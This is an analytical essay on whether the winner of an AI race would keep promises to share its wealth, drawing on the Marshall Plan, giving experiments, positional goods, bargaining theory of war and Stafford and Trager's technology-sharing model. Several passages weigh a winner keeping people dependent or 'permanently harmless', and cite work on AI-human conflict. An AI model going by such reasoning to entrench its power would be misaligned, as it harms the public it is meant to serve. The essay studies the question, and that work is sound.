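The United States once made a very large transfer that nobody could have forced it to make. From 1948 it gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan to rebuild after the Second World War, roughly nine-tenths of it as grants. The total was about 5% of America's 1948 output, or a little over 1% of output a year while the plan ran. When the plan began, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it shared the secrets of making them much less freely than it shared its money.

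George Marshall, the secretary of state, had offered the aid in a speech at Harvard in June 1947, saying that American policy was directed against hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos. Congress hesitated over the cost. In February 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and within weeks Congress passed the plan. American leaders also wanted Europe to recover so that it could buy American goods and help resist the Soviet Union. The United States therefore had strong reasons to pay that had nothing to do with a promise, since it would have lost a good deal if Western Europe had collapsed.

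Americans are now more than four times as rich per person as they were in 1948, but in 2024 the United States spent only 0.22% of its national income on foreign aid, about a fifth of the share it devoted to the Marshall Plan. It gave a smaller share because it no longer saw the same need.

This seriously weakens the Marshall Plan as a reason to trust a rich winner. An AI winner would have no Soviet Union to contain and no need for foreign customers. Of the motives behind the plan, only sympathy for people in distress would clearly remain. Sympathy influenced some Americans in 1948, but we can't tell how much Congress would have spent out of sympathy alone.

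### Experiments with millionaires and larger stakes

In historical cases, the effect of wealth is mixed up with other differences between givers. Experiments can partly isolate it, though they involve much smaller sums.

For *Giving behavior of millionaires*, Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) recruited Dutch bank customers with at least €1 million in their accounts. Some played the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split €100 and the other has to accept the result. Others played the ultimatum game with the same sum, in which the second player can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. The millionaires knew that the other player might have a low income.

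The rich participants gave away most of the money and were more generous than participants in any earlier study. They gave more in the dictator game, where the poorer player had no power, than in the ultimatum game, where that player could punish them. This may be because people treat the dictator game as a chance to be charitable and the ultimatum game as a negotiation. If the winner of the AI race behaved the same way, the public's inability to enforce the promise might not matter much.

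The result supports the abundance argument for small fixed amounts. For someone with €1 million, €100 is a ten-thousandth of their money, so even giving away all €100 was a trivial sacrifice. But the researchers provided the money as part of a game about sharing. These millionaires could presumably have sent €100 to a poor stranger on any other day, and the experiment didn't measure how often they did. An AI winner that broke its promise would be in the same position as a millionaire on one of those days, with no game to prompt sharing, unless the promise itself served as a prompt.

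To learn about percentage pledges, we need to know whether people give a different share when the sum grows. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) combined earlier experiments in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*. In the ultimatum game, the size of the sum made little difference to the share people offered. In the dictator game, people gave a slightly smaller share when more money was at stake.

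This is mildly reassuring. Someone who gives away 30% of $10 will probably still give something out of $1,000. But the share declined in the game where the recipient is powerless, the one that resembles an AI winner's position. The decline was also small only over sums that researchers could afford to hand out. If the share fell slightly with every tenfold increase, it could fall a long way over the many tenfold increases between a laboratory payment and the resources of a solar system. It might also level off, and we could not run an experiment to find out.

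Smeets and colleagues studied people who were much richer than usual but had an ordinary sum to share, whereas the studies that Larney and colleagues reviewed mostly changed the sum without changing how rich the players were. A winner that had promised a percentage would be enormously rich and also owe an enormous amount, and nobody has run an experiment that combines the two.

### How far an AI winner would differ

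None of these givers was nearly as rich as an AI winner might be. A fortune of $1 trillion is about 1% of what the world produces in a year, while people who make the abundance argument often imagine an economy a million times as large as today's. Someone with $20 billion can still run out of money by trying to buy a large company or colonise Mars. So a defender of the argument can say that no one has tested it, because everyone so far has still wanted things that were expensive even for them.

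This defence works better for some of the failures than for others. OpenAI needed money to compete, and governments were short of vaccines in 2021, so scarcity explains much of what happened in both cases. It is harder to blame scarcity for rich countries' record on the aid target. They faced only the budget limits that any government faces, and they had promised less than 1% of their income. A much larger economy would help them keep that promise only if it changed how governments wanted to spend the money.

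Most of these givers also faced some outside pressure, which usually pushed them towards paying. Two attorneys general could scrutinise OpenAI's plan, billionaires want admiration and tax relief, foundations have to meet legal minimums, and the United States needed allies. People fell short even under this much pressure, which is a bad sign for an actor under none. The Dutch millionaires are an exception because they gave more to people who couldn't punish them, but they were giving out of €100 that someone else had just given them.

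## Would a winner hold back to stay ahead of everyone else?

Nearly all of those givers could still think of something else to buy. An AI winner might run out of things to buy and still want to be richer than everyone else. Its lead depends on what other people have, so even a gift too small for the winner to miss could reduce that lead. This loss belongs in *K*, which covers what the winner loses by sharing other than resources, and greater abundance may not shrink it.

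### What growth cannot multiply

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on having more or better than others. The idea comes from the economist Fred Hirsch's 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. In the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, his son Donald gives the later example of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which put its course materials online for anyone to use but stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education.

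Some positional goods, such as the presidency of a company or an original Rembrandt, would stay scarce however capable AI became. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds land, location and human attention, and asks whether people will spend the money they save on cheaper goods competing for these. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people whose needs are met to increasingly pursue status. It predicts that work verifiably done by a human will become a luxury, partly because the buyer gets someone's undivided attention.

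A winner that shared could still buy such things. Suppose it holds 10¹⁵ units of resources and ten billion other people hold 1 unit each. If it gives away 1%, divided equally, each person gains 1,000 units. The winner still has about 99 times as much as everyone else combined, and could outbid them all for any beach or painting. Even if richer bidders pushed up the price of a beach house a thousandfold, the increase would be trivial to a winner with 990 trillion units. However, the winner might notice that its lead over other people had shrunk.

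### How much people will give up to be ahead

In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005), an economist, asks readers to choose between two houses. One has 3,000 square feet in a place where everyone else has 2,000, and the other has 4,000 where everyone else has 6,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. With holidays, though, most would rather have four weeks while others get six than two weeks while others get one. Frank therefore calls housing positional and holidays nonpositional, though he doesn't claim that people ignore how much holiday others get or how big their own house is.

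For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway gave 257 staff and students at Harvard's school of public health several hypothetical choices. In one, they could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices either way. About half the respondents chose the lower income.

A larger survey suggests that this overstates how common the preference is. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between €3,000 a month while others received €2,000 and €4,000 while others received €6,000. Only 32.8% chose the lower income, although it meant giving up a quarter of their money, rather than the half given up in the smaller survey. A larger share chose the higher income, and the rest had no preference. Respondents who said they often compared themselves with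 others were more likely to choose the lower income.

The German data also show some sign that people satisfied with their income cared more about being ahead. That would make sense, since someone short of money has a good reason to take the extra €1,000. If so, abundance could in this respect make the winner less likely to keep its promise, because a winner with no unmet needs would have nothing to weigh against its rank.

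People seem to care less about being ahead in some of the things a fixed-amount pledge would provide. *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway in which health and safety were among the least positional goods. The difference is only one of degree, since *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* found that people care about what others have even for insurance, which is usually considered nonpositional.

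These income questions, however, have a serious weakness as a guide to what an AI winner would do, because they all make people choose between being ahead and being behind. The winner in our example would be far ahead whether it shared or not. Somebody who would give up $50,000 to avoid being the poorest person in town might give up nothing to go from twice as rich as the neighbours to ten times as rich. The University of Vermont, reporting on Solnick's later research, summed up what Americans want as being "just ahead of the Joneses".

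Experiments on exclusive products come closer to the winner's situation. In one of several that the economist Alex Imas describes in *What will be scarce?*, he and Kristof Madarasz found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, picked at random, would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't show off, and Imas concludes that people enjoy having what others lack. A winner with this taste might value a life-extending drug more if nobody else could have it. But it could also satisfy the taste by owning old paintings and let everyone have the drug.

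Imas's later work with Graelin Mandel suggests that exclusivity matters less for AI-made goods, which are mostly what an AI winner would be handing out. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made art print but only 21% to the value of an AI-generated one, apparently because people assume a machine could always make more.

### Rank, gap or ratio?

How much a winner minds sharing depends on how it measures its lead. If it cares only about rank, it loses nothing by sharing in our example, because it stays in first place. It could give 99.99% of its fortune to the ten billion people and still be about a million times as rich as any of them.

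A winner might instead care about the absolute gap between its holdings and a typical person's. That gap shrinks by 1%, almost entirely because of what the winner gave away, since the 1,000 units each person gained are negligible beside a gap of nearly 10¹⁵. Such a winner is in practically the same position as one with linear utility and no concern for status. It minds losing the 10¹³ units, and would mind almost as much if they had disappeared instead of going to other people.

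The third possibility is that the winner cares about the ratio, or more precisely its logarithm, so that each tenfold increase in its lead is worth the same. Before the gift it is 10¹⁵ times as rich as anyone else, and afterwards about 10¹² times. The logarithm of the ratio falls from 34.5 to 27.6, a loss of about 6.9. If the winner also values its own resources logarithmically, the 1% it gives away lowers that part of its utility by only 0.01. Suppose it cares about the ratio just a hundredth as much as about its own resources. The loss of status then counts for 0.069, about seven times the material cost. **Even a slight concern of this kind dominates the decision.**

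Greater abundance doesn't help. If the winner owes everyone a fixed 1,000 units, sharing cuts the ratio of its wealth to theirs by the same factor however rich it is, so the loss stays at 6.9 while the material cost approaches zero. With a percentage pledge, the loss grows as the winner gets richer. If the winner were a hundred times richer, 1% of its fortune would give each person 100,000 units, and the loss would rise to 11.5.

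All this assumes that the winner's satisfaction depends on the logarithm of its lead, so that falling from 10¹⁵ times as rich as another person to 10¹² times would be exactly as painful as falling from a thousand times as rich to equality. It is hard to believe many people would feel that way. A winner might instead measure its lead by its share of the two parties' combined wealth. In the first case, that share would fall by only about a trillionth, and the winner would have no reason to care. Concern for the ratio weakens the abundance argument most when the winner cares about further multiples of an already astronomical lead.

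The best evidence on which measure people use favours rank. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) uses Gallup surveys from 109 countries to compare people's incomes with how they rated their lives. A person's income rank within their country predicted the ratings better than absolute income did. It also generally did better than measures that take account of how much more other people earn. In 79 of the 88 countries where this second comparison was possible, the best model counted only how many people earned more and how many earned less.

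If a winner felt the same way, it could share very generously without losing status. But these are correlations, and the surveys typically covered between 1,000 and 3,000 people per country, so they could have included hardly any billionaires. The link between rank and well-being also varied widely across countries. It was about three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least, and about 80% weaker in the countries with the most civic engagement than in those with the least.

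### Comparisons with near-equals

Frank argues that people compare themselves mainly with those around them. He cites a study that found a woman was 16 to 25% more likely to look for paid work if her sister's husband earned more than her own. His evolutionary explanation is that falling behind a local rival could be fatal in a famine, while the wealth of distant strangers made no difference.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that in most countries, people with incomes close to a respondent's own seemed to matter no more than people much richer or poorer. This complicates Frank's claim but doesn't refute it, because a sister may be close to someone in every respect except income. The researchers ranked people against their whole country and couldn't identify their relatives or neighbours.

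If Frank is right, the people who run a winning company would care more about one another's fortunes than about the public's. If one of Anthropic's seven founders gave away the promised 80% while the other six broke their word, that founder would become the poorest of the seven, but if they all kept the promise, their order would stay the same. So a founder who cared about rank would find the promise much easier to keep after seeing the others keep it.

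### Status from giving

Generosity can bring status. Scott Alexander points out in *Open Thread 415* that wealth is only one kind of status. Jeff Bezos is far richer than the politician Bernie Sanders, the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai or the singer Dolly Parton, but each has a standing that his money can't buy. Alexander admits that permanent inequality might grate on some people even if everyone were rich, because a neighbour could own "a 20% bigger moon" for ever. He encourages readers who want to outdo their neighbours in the distant future to aim to be remembered among "the benefactors of humanity".

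An AI winner could earn that distinction with a small share of its wealth. In our example, the 1% it gives away is a thousand times everything the recipients owned before. Even a winner that gave away 0.1% would be the greatest benefactor in history, and nobody else would be rich enough to compete for the title. So wanting admiration is a plausible reason to pay for a modest income for everyone, but a poor reason to pay more. A winner that wants gratitude may also prefer giving people unexpected gifts to paying them what it owes.

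Some people dislike being ahead. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of inequality aversion, people dislike having less than others and also, usually less strongly, having more. The utility of someone ahead of everybody is her own money minus β times her average lead, where β is at least 0 and less than 1. If there is only one other person, giving that person a dollar reduces her lead by two dollars, because she has one less and the other person has one more. She therefore gains by giving if β is greater than 0.5.

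The result is different with ten billion recipients. Giving away a dollar still makes her a dollar poorer, but it raises the average recipient's wealth by only a ten-billionth of a dollar. Her average lead shrinks by barely more than a dollar, so she gains from giving only if β is almost exactly 1. Someone with a β of 0.6 would share with one partner in a laboratory experiment but would give nothing if the recipients were everyone in the world.

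This calculation assumes that the winner values its own money linearly. If extra money matters less to it as it gets richer, a mild dislike of inequality can be enough to make it share. Suppose that the winner in our example is uncomfortable with being 10¹⁵ times as rich as other people, and gives the logarithm of that ratio a hundredth of the weight it gives its own resources. The 0.069 now counts in favour of sharing, and outweighs the 0.01 that the winner loses by sharing. A winner that cares about ratios could have a strong reason to share if it is uncomfortable with its lead, or a strong reason to refuse if it enjoys it.

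### Which promises would cost the winner its lead?

The table compares three promises. The first two are made to the ten billion people in our example. The third is the even split from Forethought's example, in which one power ends up with 10,000 units and owes half of them to a defeated rival that has 1 unit.

| What the winner promised | Rank if it pays | Fall in the absolute gap | Fall in the logarithm of the ratio | Material cost with logarithmic utility |
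|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for each of ten billion people | First | 0.001% | 0.69 | 0.00001 |
| 1% of its fortune, shared among ten billion people | First | 1% | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Half of its fortune to one rival | Joint first | 100% | 9.2 | 0.69 |

An even split is the hardest of these promises for a status-seeking winner to keep, because the winner would give up its lead by every measure. It would also probably be sharing with the rival it spent years trying to beat. Keeping the promise would create a near-equal, which an AI winner doesn't have when the promise falls due. For a state, losing its lead may also mean losing some of its security.

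A promise of a modest floor for billions of people is much safer. The winner keeps its rank and almost all of the absolute gap, and the recipients are mostly strangers with whom it has little reason to compare itself. It loses much more on the third measure, the logarithm of the ratio. Doubling what everyone else has lowers that by 0.69, which is 69,000 times the material cost. But the winner would break its promise for that reason only if it minded strangers going from a quadrillionth of its wealth to two quadrillionths.

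A winner that enjoys being needed is a more realistic danger. People who depend on it for food and medicine have to seek its favour, and they could stop if they had a guaranteed income that only just covered their needs. The winner could therefore lose most of what it enjoys by keeping a promise that takes almost none of its resources. It might well be willing to spend the same money on gifts that it could withdraw from anyone who displeased it.

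## Would a winner fear the people it enriches?

A guaranteed income would let people live without seeking the winner's favour, and would also let them organise, hire experts and build things. A winner might withhold the money because it expects people to use it against the winner. *K* should therefore include the winner's loss of security as well as its loss of status, and the winner has to weigh that loss even if the money itself matters very little to it.

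### When the other side can't promise to stay peaceful

Political scientists know this problem from the study of war. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would usually prefer some division of it to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to agree on one. States may hide or exaggerate their strength and their willingness to fight. They may also face a commitment problem, which is a failure to reach or keep a deal because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. This can happen even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly, because no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements.

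*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of war to a large, rapid shift in power. Suppose two states divide the income from a territory, worth 1 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that income, and the victor would keep the rest. If each state has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.4 a year to each, so both would rather split the income equally and get 0.5.

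Now suppose one state is rising and by next year will have a 90% chance of winning. War will then be worth 0.72 a year to the rising state, so it will accept no less, and the declining state will get at most 0.28. The rising state could compensate the declining state by giving up its entire share this year. The declining state would then get 1 now and at most 0.28 in each later year, whereas fighting now is worth 0.4 every year. If the declining state looks more than five years beyond the present and values all years equally, it does better by fighting. A promise to keep sharing equally would prevent the war, but the rising state would have no reason to keep that promise.

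In some disputes, a concession makes the side that receives it more powerful. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. In both cases, whoever held the land would be stronger in the next dispute.

An AI winner's gifts could have this effect too. Even if the recipients sincerely promised never to turn on the winner, it might doubt that their grandchildren would feel the same. The winner can't be sure that the public will stay peaceful once it has the money, just as the public can't be sure that the winner will pay. A declining state has to start a war to stop its rival from rising, but a winner only has to keep what it has. Because that is so much easier, a much smaller fear could be enough to stop the winner from sharing.

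Before the race ends, the state that is falling behind may fear the leader. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A credible promise to share would give the trailing state less reason to attack.

### The dispute over relative gains

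In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about how often such fears prevent cooperation. Joseph Grieco held that a state judges a deal partly by whether its partner gains more, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote the state's utility as its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own. If a trade deal gives one state 10 and its partner 15, the first state accepts only if *k* is below 2. Grieco expected *k* to be larger between rivals than between allies, but never zero.

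Gifts do worse than trade under this formula. A state that gives away 10 becomes 10 poorer and loses 20 relative to the recipient, so its utility changes by −10 − 20*k*. If *k* is 2, its utility falls by 50, five times the loss from the money alone.

Duncan Snidal replied that relative gains matter a great deal between two states but much less among many. If two states out of twenty make a deal, one may gain slightly more than the other, but both pull ahead of the remaining eighteen. A state that refuses every such deal gets left behind. This argument gives an AI winner little reason to share, because it has no comparable outsiders to pull ahead of. But the number of recipients still matters. A gift spread over ten billion people barely strengthens any one of them, and the winner would face all of that added strength only if they united.

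In a 1991 article, Powell argued that states needn't care about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, two states first decide whether to cooperate economically and then whether to attack, and the side that gained more has a better chance of winning a war. If the losses from fighting are small enough to make an attack worthwhile, the fear of falling behind can prevent cooperation. If the losses are too large for either side to attack, each can let the other gain more, because the extra wealth is no threat.

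Grieco's formula implies that a winner would be reluctant to make any gift. On Powell's account, the winner would worry only about gifts that recipients could turn into a serious threat. Powell's account seems closer to how countries behave, since rich states sell food and medicine to rivals they would never sell missiles to.

### A tiny gift with a large downside

Suppose a winner with a million units of resources gives away 0.01% of them, and doing so adds 0.1 percentage points to its chance of losing everything. The gift is 100 units, but the added risk creates an expected loss of about 1,000, ten times the gift. If the winner had a billion units, the gift would be 100,000 and the expected loss about a million, because the expected loss grows with the winner's wealth.

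Diminishing returns make this problem worse, although they made small gifts easy to afford. The table uses the utility functions from the earlier comparison of pledges and assumes that a winner that loses everything is left with 1 unit.

| Winner's utility | Resources | Utility lost by giving away 0.01% | Expected utility lost through the added risk | Risk compared with gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
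| Linear, *u* = *W* | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| Linear, *u* = *W* | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Logarithmic, *u* = ln *W* | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0092 | 92 times |
| Logarithmic, *u* = ln *W* | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0138 | 138 times |
| With a ceiling, *u* = −1/*W* | 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 100,000 times |
| With a ceiling, *u* = −1/*W* | 1,000,000 | 0.0000000001 | 0.001 | 10 million times |

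An easily satisfied winner would hardly notice having slightly less, but it would lose nearly everything it values if someone overthrew it. The abundance argument works best for winners of this kind, but they are also the winners for whom a small risk of being overthrown most outweighs what they lose by sharing.

The argument also assumes that a faint sense of obligation is enough to make the winner keep its promise. Suppose the logarithmic winner has a million units, and keeping its word is worth 0.001 to it, ten times what it loses by making the gift. If the gift raises its chance of losing everything by more than about 1 in 15,000, the winner does better by breaking its promise.

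The 0.1% is only an illustration, and nobody knows how to estimate the real figure. It could be negative, because refusing to share is also dangerous. Sharing would make people more able to attack the winner, but it would also give them less reason to. If a decent income made rebellion 0.1 percentage points more likely by giving people the means, but 0.3 points less likely by making them content, the winner would be safer if it paid.

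The winner could also buy protection. Suppose spending another 1% of its fortune on defence would remove the whole risk. The winner with logarithmic utility and a million units would then lose 0.01 in utility, less than the 0.0138 it would otherwise expect to lose. Abundance helps here because a very rich winner can afford both to share and to defend itself.

But the winner might have to guard itself for as long as people had the means to threaten it. Powell points out that a state facing the endless cost of deterring an attack may prefer to fight once and remove the threat. An AI winner could likewise decide that it would be simpler to make people permanently harmless. It might then pay for their food and housing while making sure they never acquired anything they could use against it.

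### Could a dominant winner ignore the danger?

One objection is that an AI winner has nothing to fear, because its lead may be so great that resistance would be futile. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems, but only to systems about as powerful as humanity. It leaves out vastly stronger ones because the stronger side has less to lose from conflict as the gap in power becomes extreme.

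A winner would have little reason to fear the people it enriches if their power stayed proportional to what they received. The danger would be greater if their resources grew faster than the winner's, if destruction became easy, or if they joined forces.

Suppose the recipients get 0.01% of everything and invest it all. If their wealth grows at the same rate as the winner's, they never catch up. If it grows by 1% a year relative to the winner's, they catch up after about 926 years, and at 10% a year, after about 97. In an economy like the one Hanson imagines, the recipients might double their wealth every year while a less thrifty winner took two years to double its own. They would then catch up in about 27 years.

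The winner would see this coming and could stop it while still far ahead, by cutting off payments or refusing to let the recipients have more energy and raw materials. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state has good reason to keep the peace, because it gets stronger by waiting. The recipients would therefore want to wait quietly, but their rapid growth would endanger them first, because it would give the winner a reason to act before they caught up. Monteiro and Debs add that weak but rising states have sometimes gone to war anyway, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War, so the winner couldn't count on the recipients' patience.

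The winner would have little reason to fear people who spend a fixed income on food and housing. It would have much more reason to fear people promised a percentage of every new star system, because they could keep growing without asking the winner for anything.

Wealth matters less if a small group can build something catastrophic. Suppose each of ten billion recipients has only a one in ten trillion chance each year of finding both the means and the will to destroy the winner. The total annual risk is then about 0.1%, the figure in our example. Over a thousand years, the chance of destruction would be 63%, which a winner hoping to live that long could hardly ignore.

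The winner would be most vulnerable to attack soon after its victory, while its leaders and machines were all still on Earth. Once it had spread to many star systems, an engineered disease or a cyberattack on one planet probably wouldn't destroy it. The early years are also when people who have lost their jobs would most need help. But the gift adds to the danger only if it gives people something they couldn't easily get otherwise, and a monthly food delivery wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

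Even an alliance of all the recipients would be much weaker than the winner. In our earlier example, the winner that gave away 1% of its fortune was still about a trillion times as rich as any one recipient, but only 99 times as rich as all ten billion of them together. The alliance could become dangerous if it won over some of the people who ran the winner's machines, since those people might control a large part of the remaining 99%.

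Ten billion people would struggle to organise a rebellion, because each would risk losing an income by joining and would benefit from its success even without joining. But capable AI could make coordination easier. Goldstein suggests that AI systems without a government might use online polls to make joint decisions, pool money through digital banking, and start with strikes at single companies before forming forces for mutual protection. People with AI assistants could do the same, unless the winner controlled the assistants.

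None of these dangers gives a securely established winner much reason to refuse people a decent income. A winner that had only just pulled ahead would have more to fear, especially if it had promised to share technology as well as income.

### What people could do with each kind of gift

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things that countries or companies could share: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. The table ranks five gifts roughly by how much they would empower their recipients.

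| Gift | What recipients could do with it | Could the winner take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | Live better and have more free time | It could stop deliveries at once |
| Money | Buy whatever is for sale, and pool their funds | It could stop payments, but not undo what people had already bought |
| Monitored access to AI models | Use the winner's AI for tasks that the winner allows | It could cut people off at any moment |
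| Computing power | Run AI models and perhaps train their own | Easily if it rents out its own machines, but only by seizure if it has given chips away |
| Model weights | Run, copy and alter a model unsupervised | Practically never, once many people have copies |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. They come last in the table because a single transfer could give recipients a lasting capability. They could be the most dangerous gift even though they may take the fewest resources to give, since copying a file takes almost none.

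It is less certain how much power money would give people. Dennis and colleagues stress that cash is more flexible than a gift in kind. They cite an estimate that leading developers might spend as much as $1 billion on the computing power for a single training run by 2027. Paying everyone $40,000 a year would take $304 trillion annually, and if people pooled 1% of that, they could fund about 3,000 such training runs every year. However, the winner could refuse to sell them chips. If it controlled everything for sale, money might give people hardly more power than food parcels would.

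Monitored access would let the winner choose how much risk to take. It might offer narrow systems for medicine or farming instead of general ones, or models a few generations behind its best. It could also filter the models' answers, limit their speed and restrict how many copies each person ran. Each restriction would make sharing safer for the winner but less useful to everyone else. Someone with a rare disease, for example, might need a model that the winner considered too dangerous to share.

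Computing power varies in much the same way. Dennis and colleagues note that providers can adjust or withdraw access to cloud computing, where customers rent machines that stay in the provider's data centres. Future chips might also have built-in controls on what people could use them for, although it isn't yet clear whether these would work. Computing power is also of limited use without data, skilled staff and knowledge of training methods, so a winner could share one of these fairly safely while keeping the others to itself.

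Some gifts would make the winner safer. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on the positions of objects in space because a satellite collision could endanger everyone's satellites. Tools for detecting epidemics and repairing software flaws could also protect both the winner and the recipients. Such gifts make *K* negative, so a winner might keep a promise to share them even if it felt no obligation to.

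Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing may be most contentious when AI capabilities matter most strategically. When their report came out, the United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips, even though chip makers would have profited from selling them. If a state blocks profitable sales because of what a rival might do with the product, an AI winner could certainly refuse to give the same product away.

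### Why a laggard might trust technology more than money

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, show that the danger of a gift can make a promise more credible. They model a race between two states to build transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage. One state, the leader, begins with more discoveries than the other, the laggard. Every round of the race goes as follows:

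1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Any discovery may turn out to be transformative AI. If it is, the race ends, and the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later round.
4. If the race continues, the state with more discoveries decides how many to share.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, each round of research costs 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. One discovery in ten is transformative AI, so a leader working alone would need 25 rounds on average to reach it. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a round to a state that keeps it to itself, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each state also loses an expected 0.25 a round to accidents for every state that does research. Winning the race is worth 1 a round, and losing it costs 4.

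Under Stafford and Trager's proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to acting as they would without a pact, which in this example means racing until somebody wins.

The leader gains 0.9 a round from its new discovery and loses 0.45 by sharing the old one. The laggard gains 0.45 without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents, and the leader is sure to win. The laggard gives up its chance of victory in return for a steady supply of technology until the race ends.

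In this example the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The leader also has to be afraid of losing. If the loser lost 1 a round instead of 4, the leader wouldn't share at any gap.

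Now suppose the leader keeps its technology and pays the laggard to stay out of the race. Each new discovery widens the gap. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would give up even without being paid, and the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing again just before that point, while it still had a chance. The leader would expect that and stop paying a little earlier, so the laggard would resume racing earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every previous step, so the deal collapses before the first payment. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

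Shared technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race, but it doesn't always work better than payment. If discoveries come slowly, the payments may last so long that the laggard willingly accepts them, and Stafford and Trager find cases in which only payment would work. Payment fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

They also consider whether the laggard could cheat by doing research in secret, taking the leader's technology while trying to overtake it. The pact then fails for some values but survives for others, even without inspections, because secret research is expensive, risks an accident that would reveal it and is unlikely to succeed.

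The pact covers only the race. The leader doesn't share its final discovery, and neither state has any further moves once transformative AI exists. The laggard can threaten to go back to racing until the leader wins, after which the threat is worthless. The model is a good reason to expect that technology-sharing could restrain a leader before it wins, but the laggard has no way in it to enforce a promise that falls due afterwards.

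Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Some of those countries were close to being able to build one, and they insisted on help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up the option. The final treaty promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries are now capable of developing nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

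It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty explains. Many countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to pursue weapons. If those studies are right, a winner would have some reason to fear that the countries it helps could become a threat.

The treaty also committed the nuclear powers to work towards giving up their own arsenals, but it set no date. More than half a century later, all five that it recognises still have theirs. Their fear of one another may be enough to explain this. But other countries, which could respond to a cut in civilian help by building weapons, had no comparable way to punish the nuclear powers for keeping theirs.

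### Safe gifts and promises people can enforce

The features that make a gift safe for the winner also make it easy to take away. People who receive food can't do much if the deliveries stop, and people who rely on monitored access to an AI doctor can lose it instantly. People with chips, model weights and the knowledge to use them would have a way to respond if the winner cut them off, so a fearful winner would refuse to hand those over.

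Dennis and colleagues point out that countries that plan around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if a leading AI state withdrew them. A country might close its medical schools because the winner's machines treated everyone for free. The winner could then demand obedience by threatening to switch the machines off, a threat it couldn't have made without first offering help.

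As a partial answer, a winner could give people things that make them self-sufficient but not powerful, such as farms, solar panels, factories for ordinary medicines and instructions for repairing them. The recipients couldn't use these to force it to keep paying, but they would suffer less if it stopped. A winner that wanted people to be safe, and feared them only slightly, should be willing to do this. One that refused might care more about keeping people dependent than about its own security. Even so, people would keep these things only as long as the winner chose not to seize them.

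### What happened to Britain's share of the atomic bomb

The United States once promised to share a decisive technology with its closest ally and then broke the promise. In 1941 British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and passed their findings to the Americans. The American project soon overtook the British one, and by early 1943 its managers had largely stopped sharing information with Britain.

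Winston Churchill pressed Franklin Roosevelt to restore the partnership. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, they promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent, and to resume exchanging information. British scientists then joined the American project. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it.

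Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the war ended in September. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from giving other countries secret information about nuclear weapons and made no exception for Britain. Just over two weeks earlier, he had signed a law lending Britain $3.75 billion. The United States was willing to lend its ally billions of dollars while withholding information that it could have copied for almost nothing.

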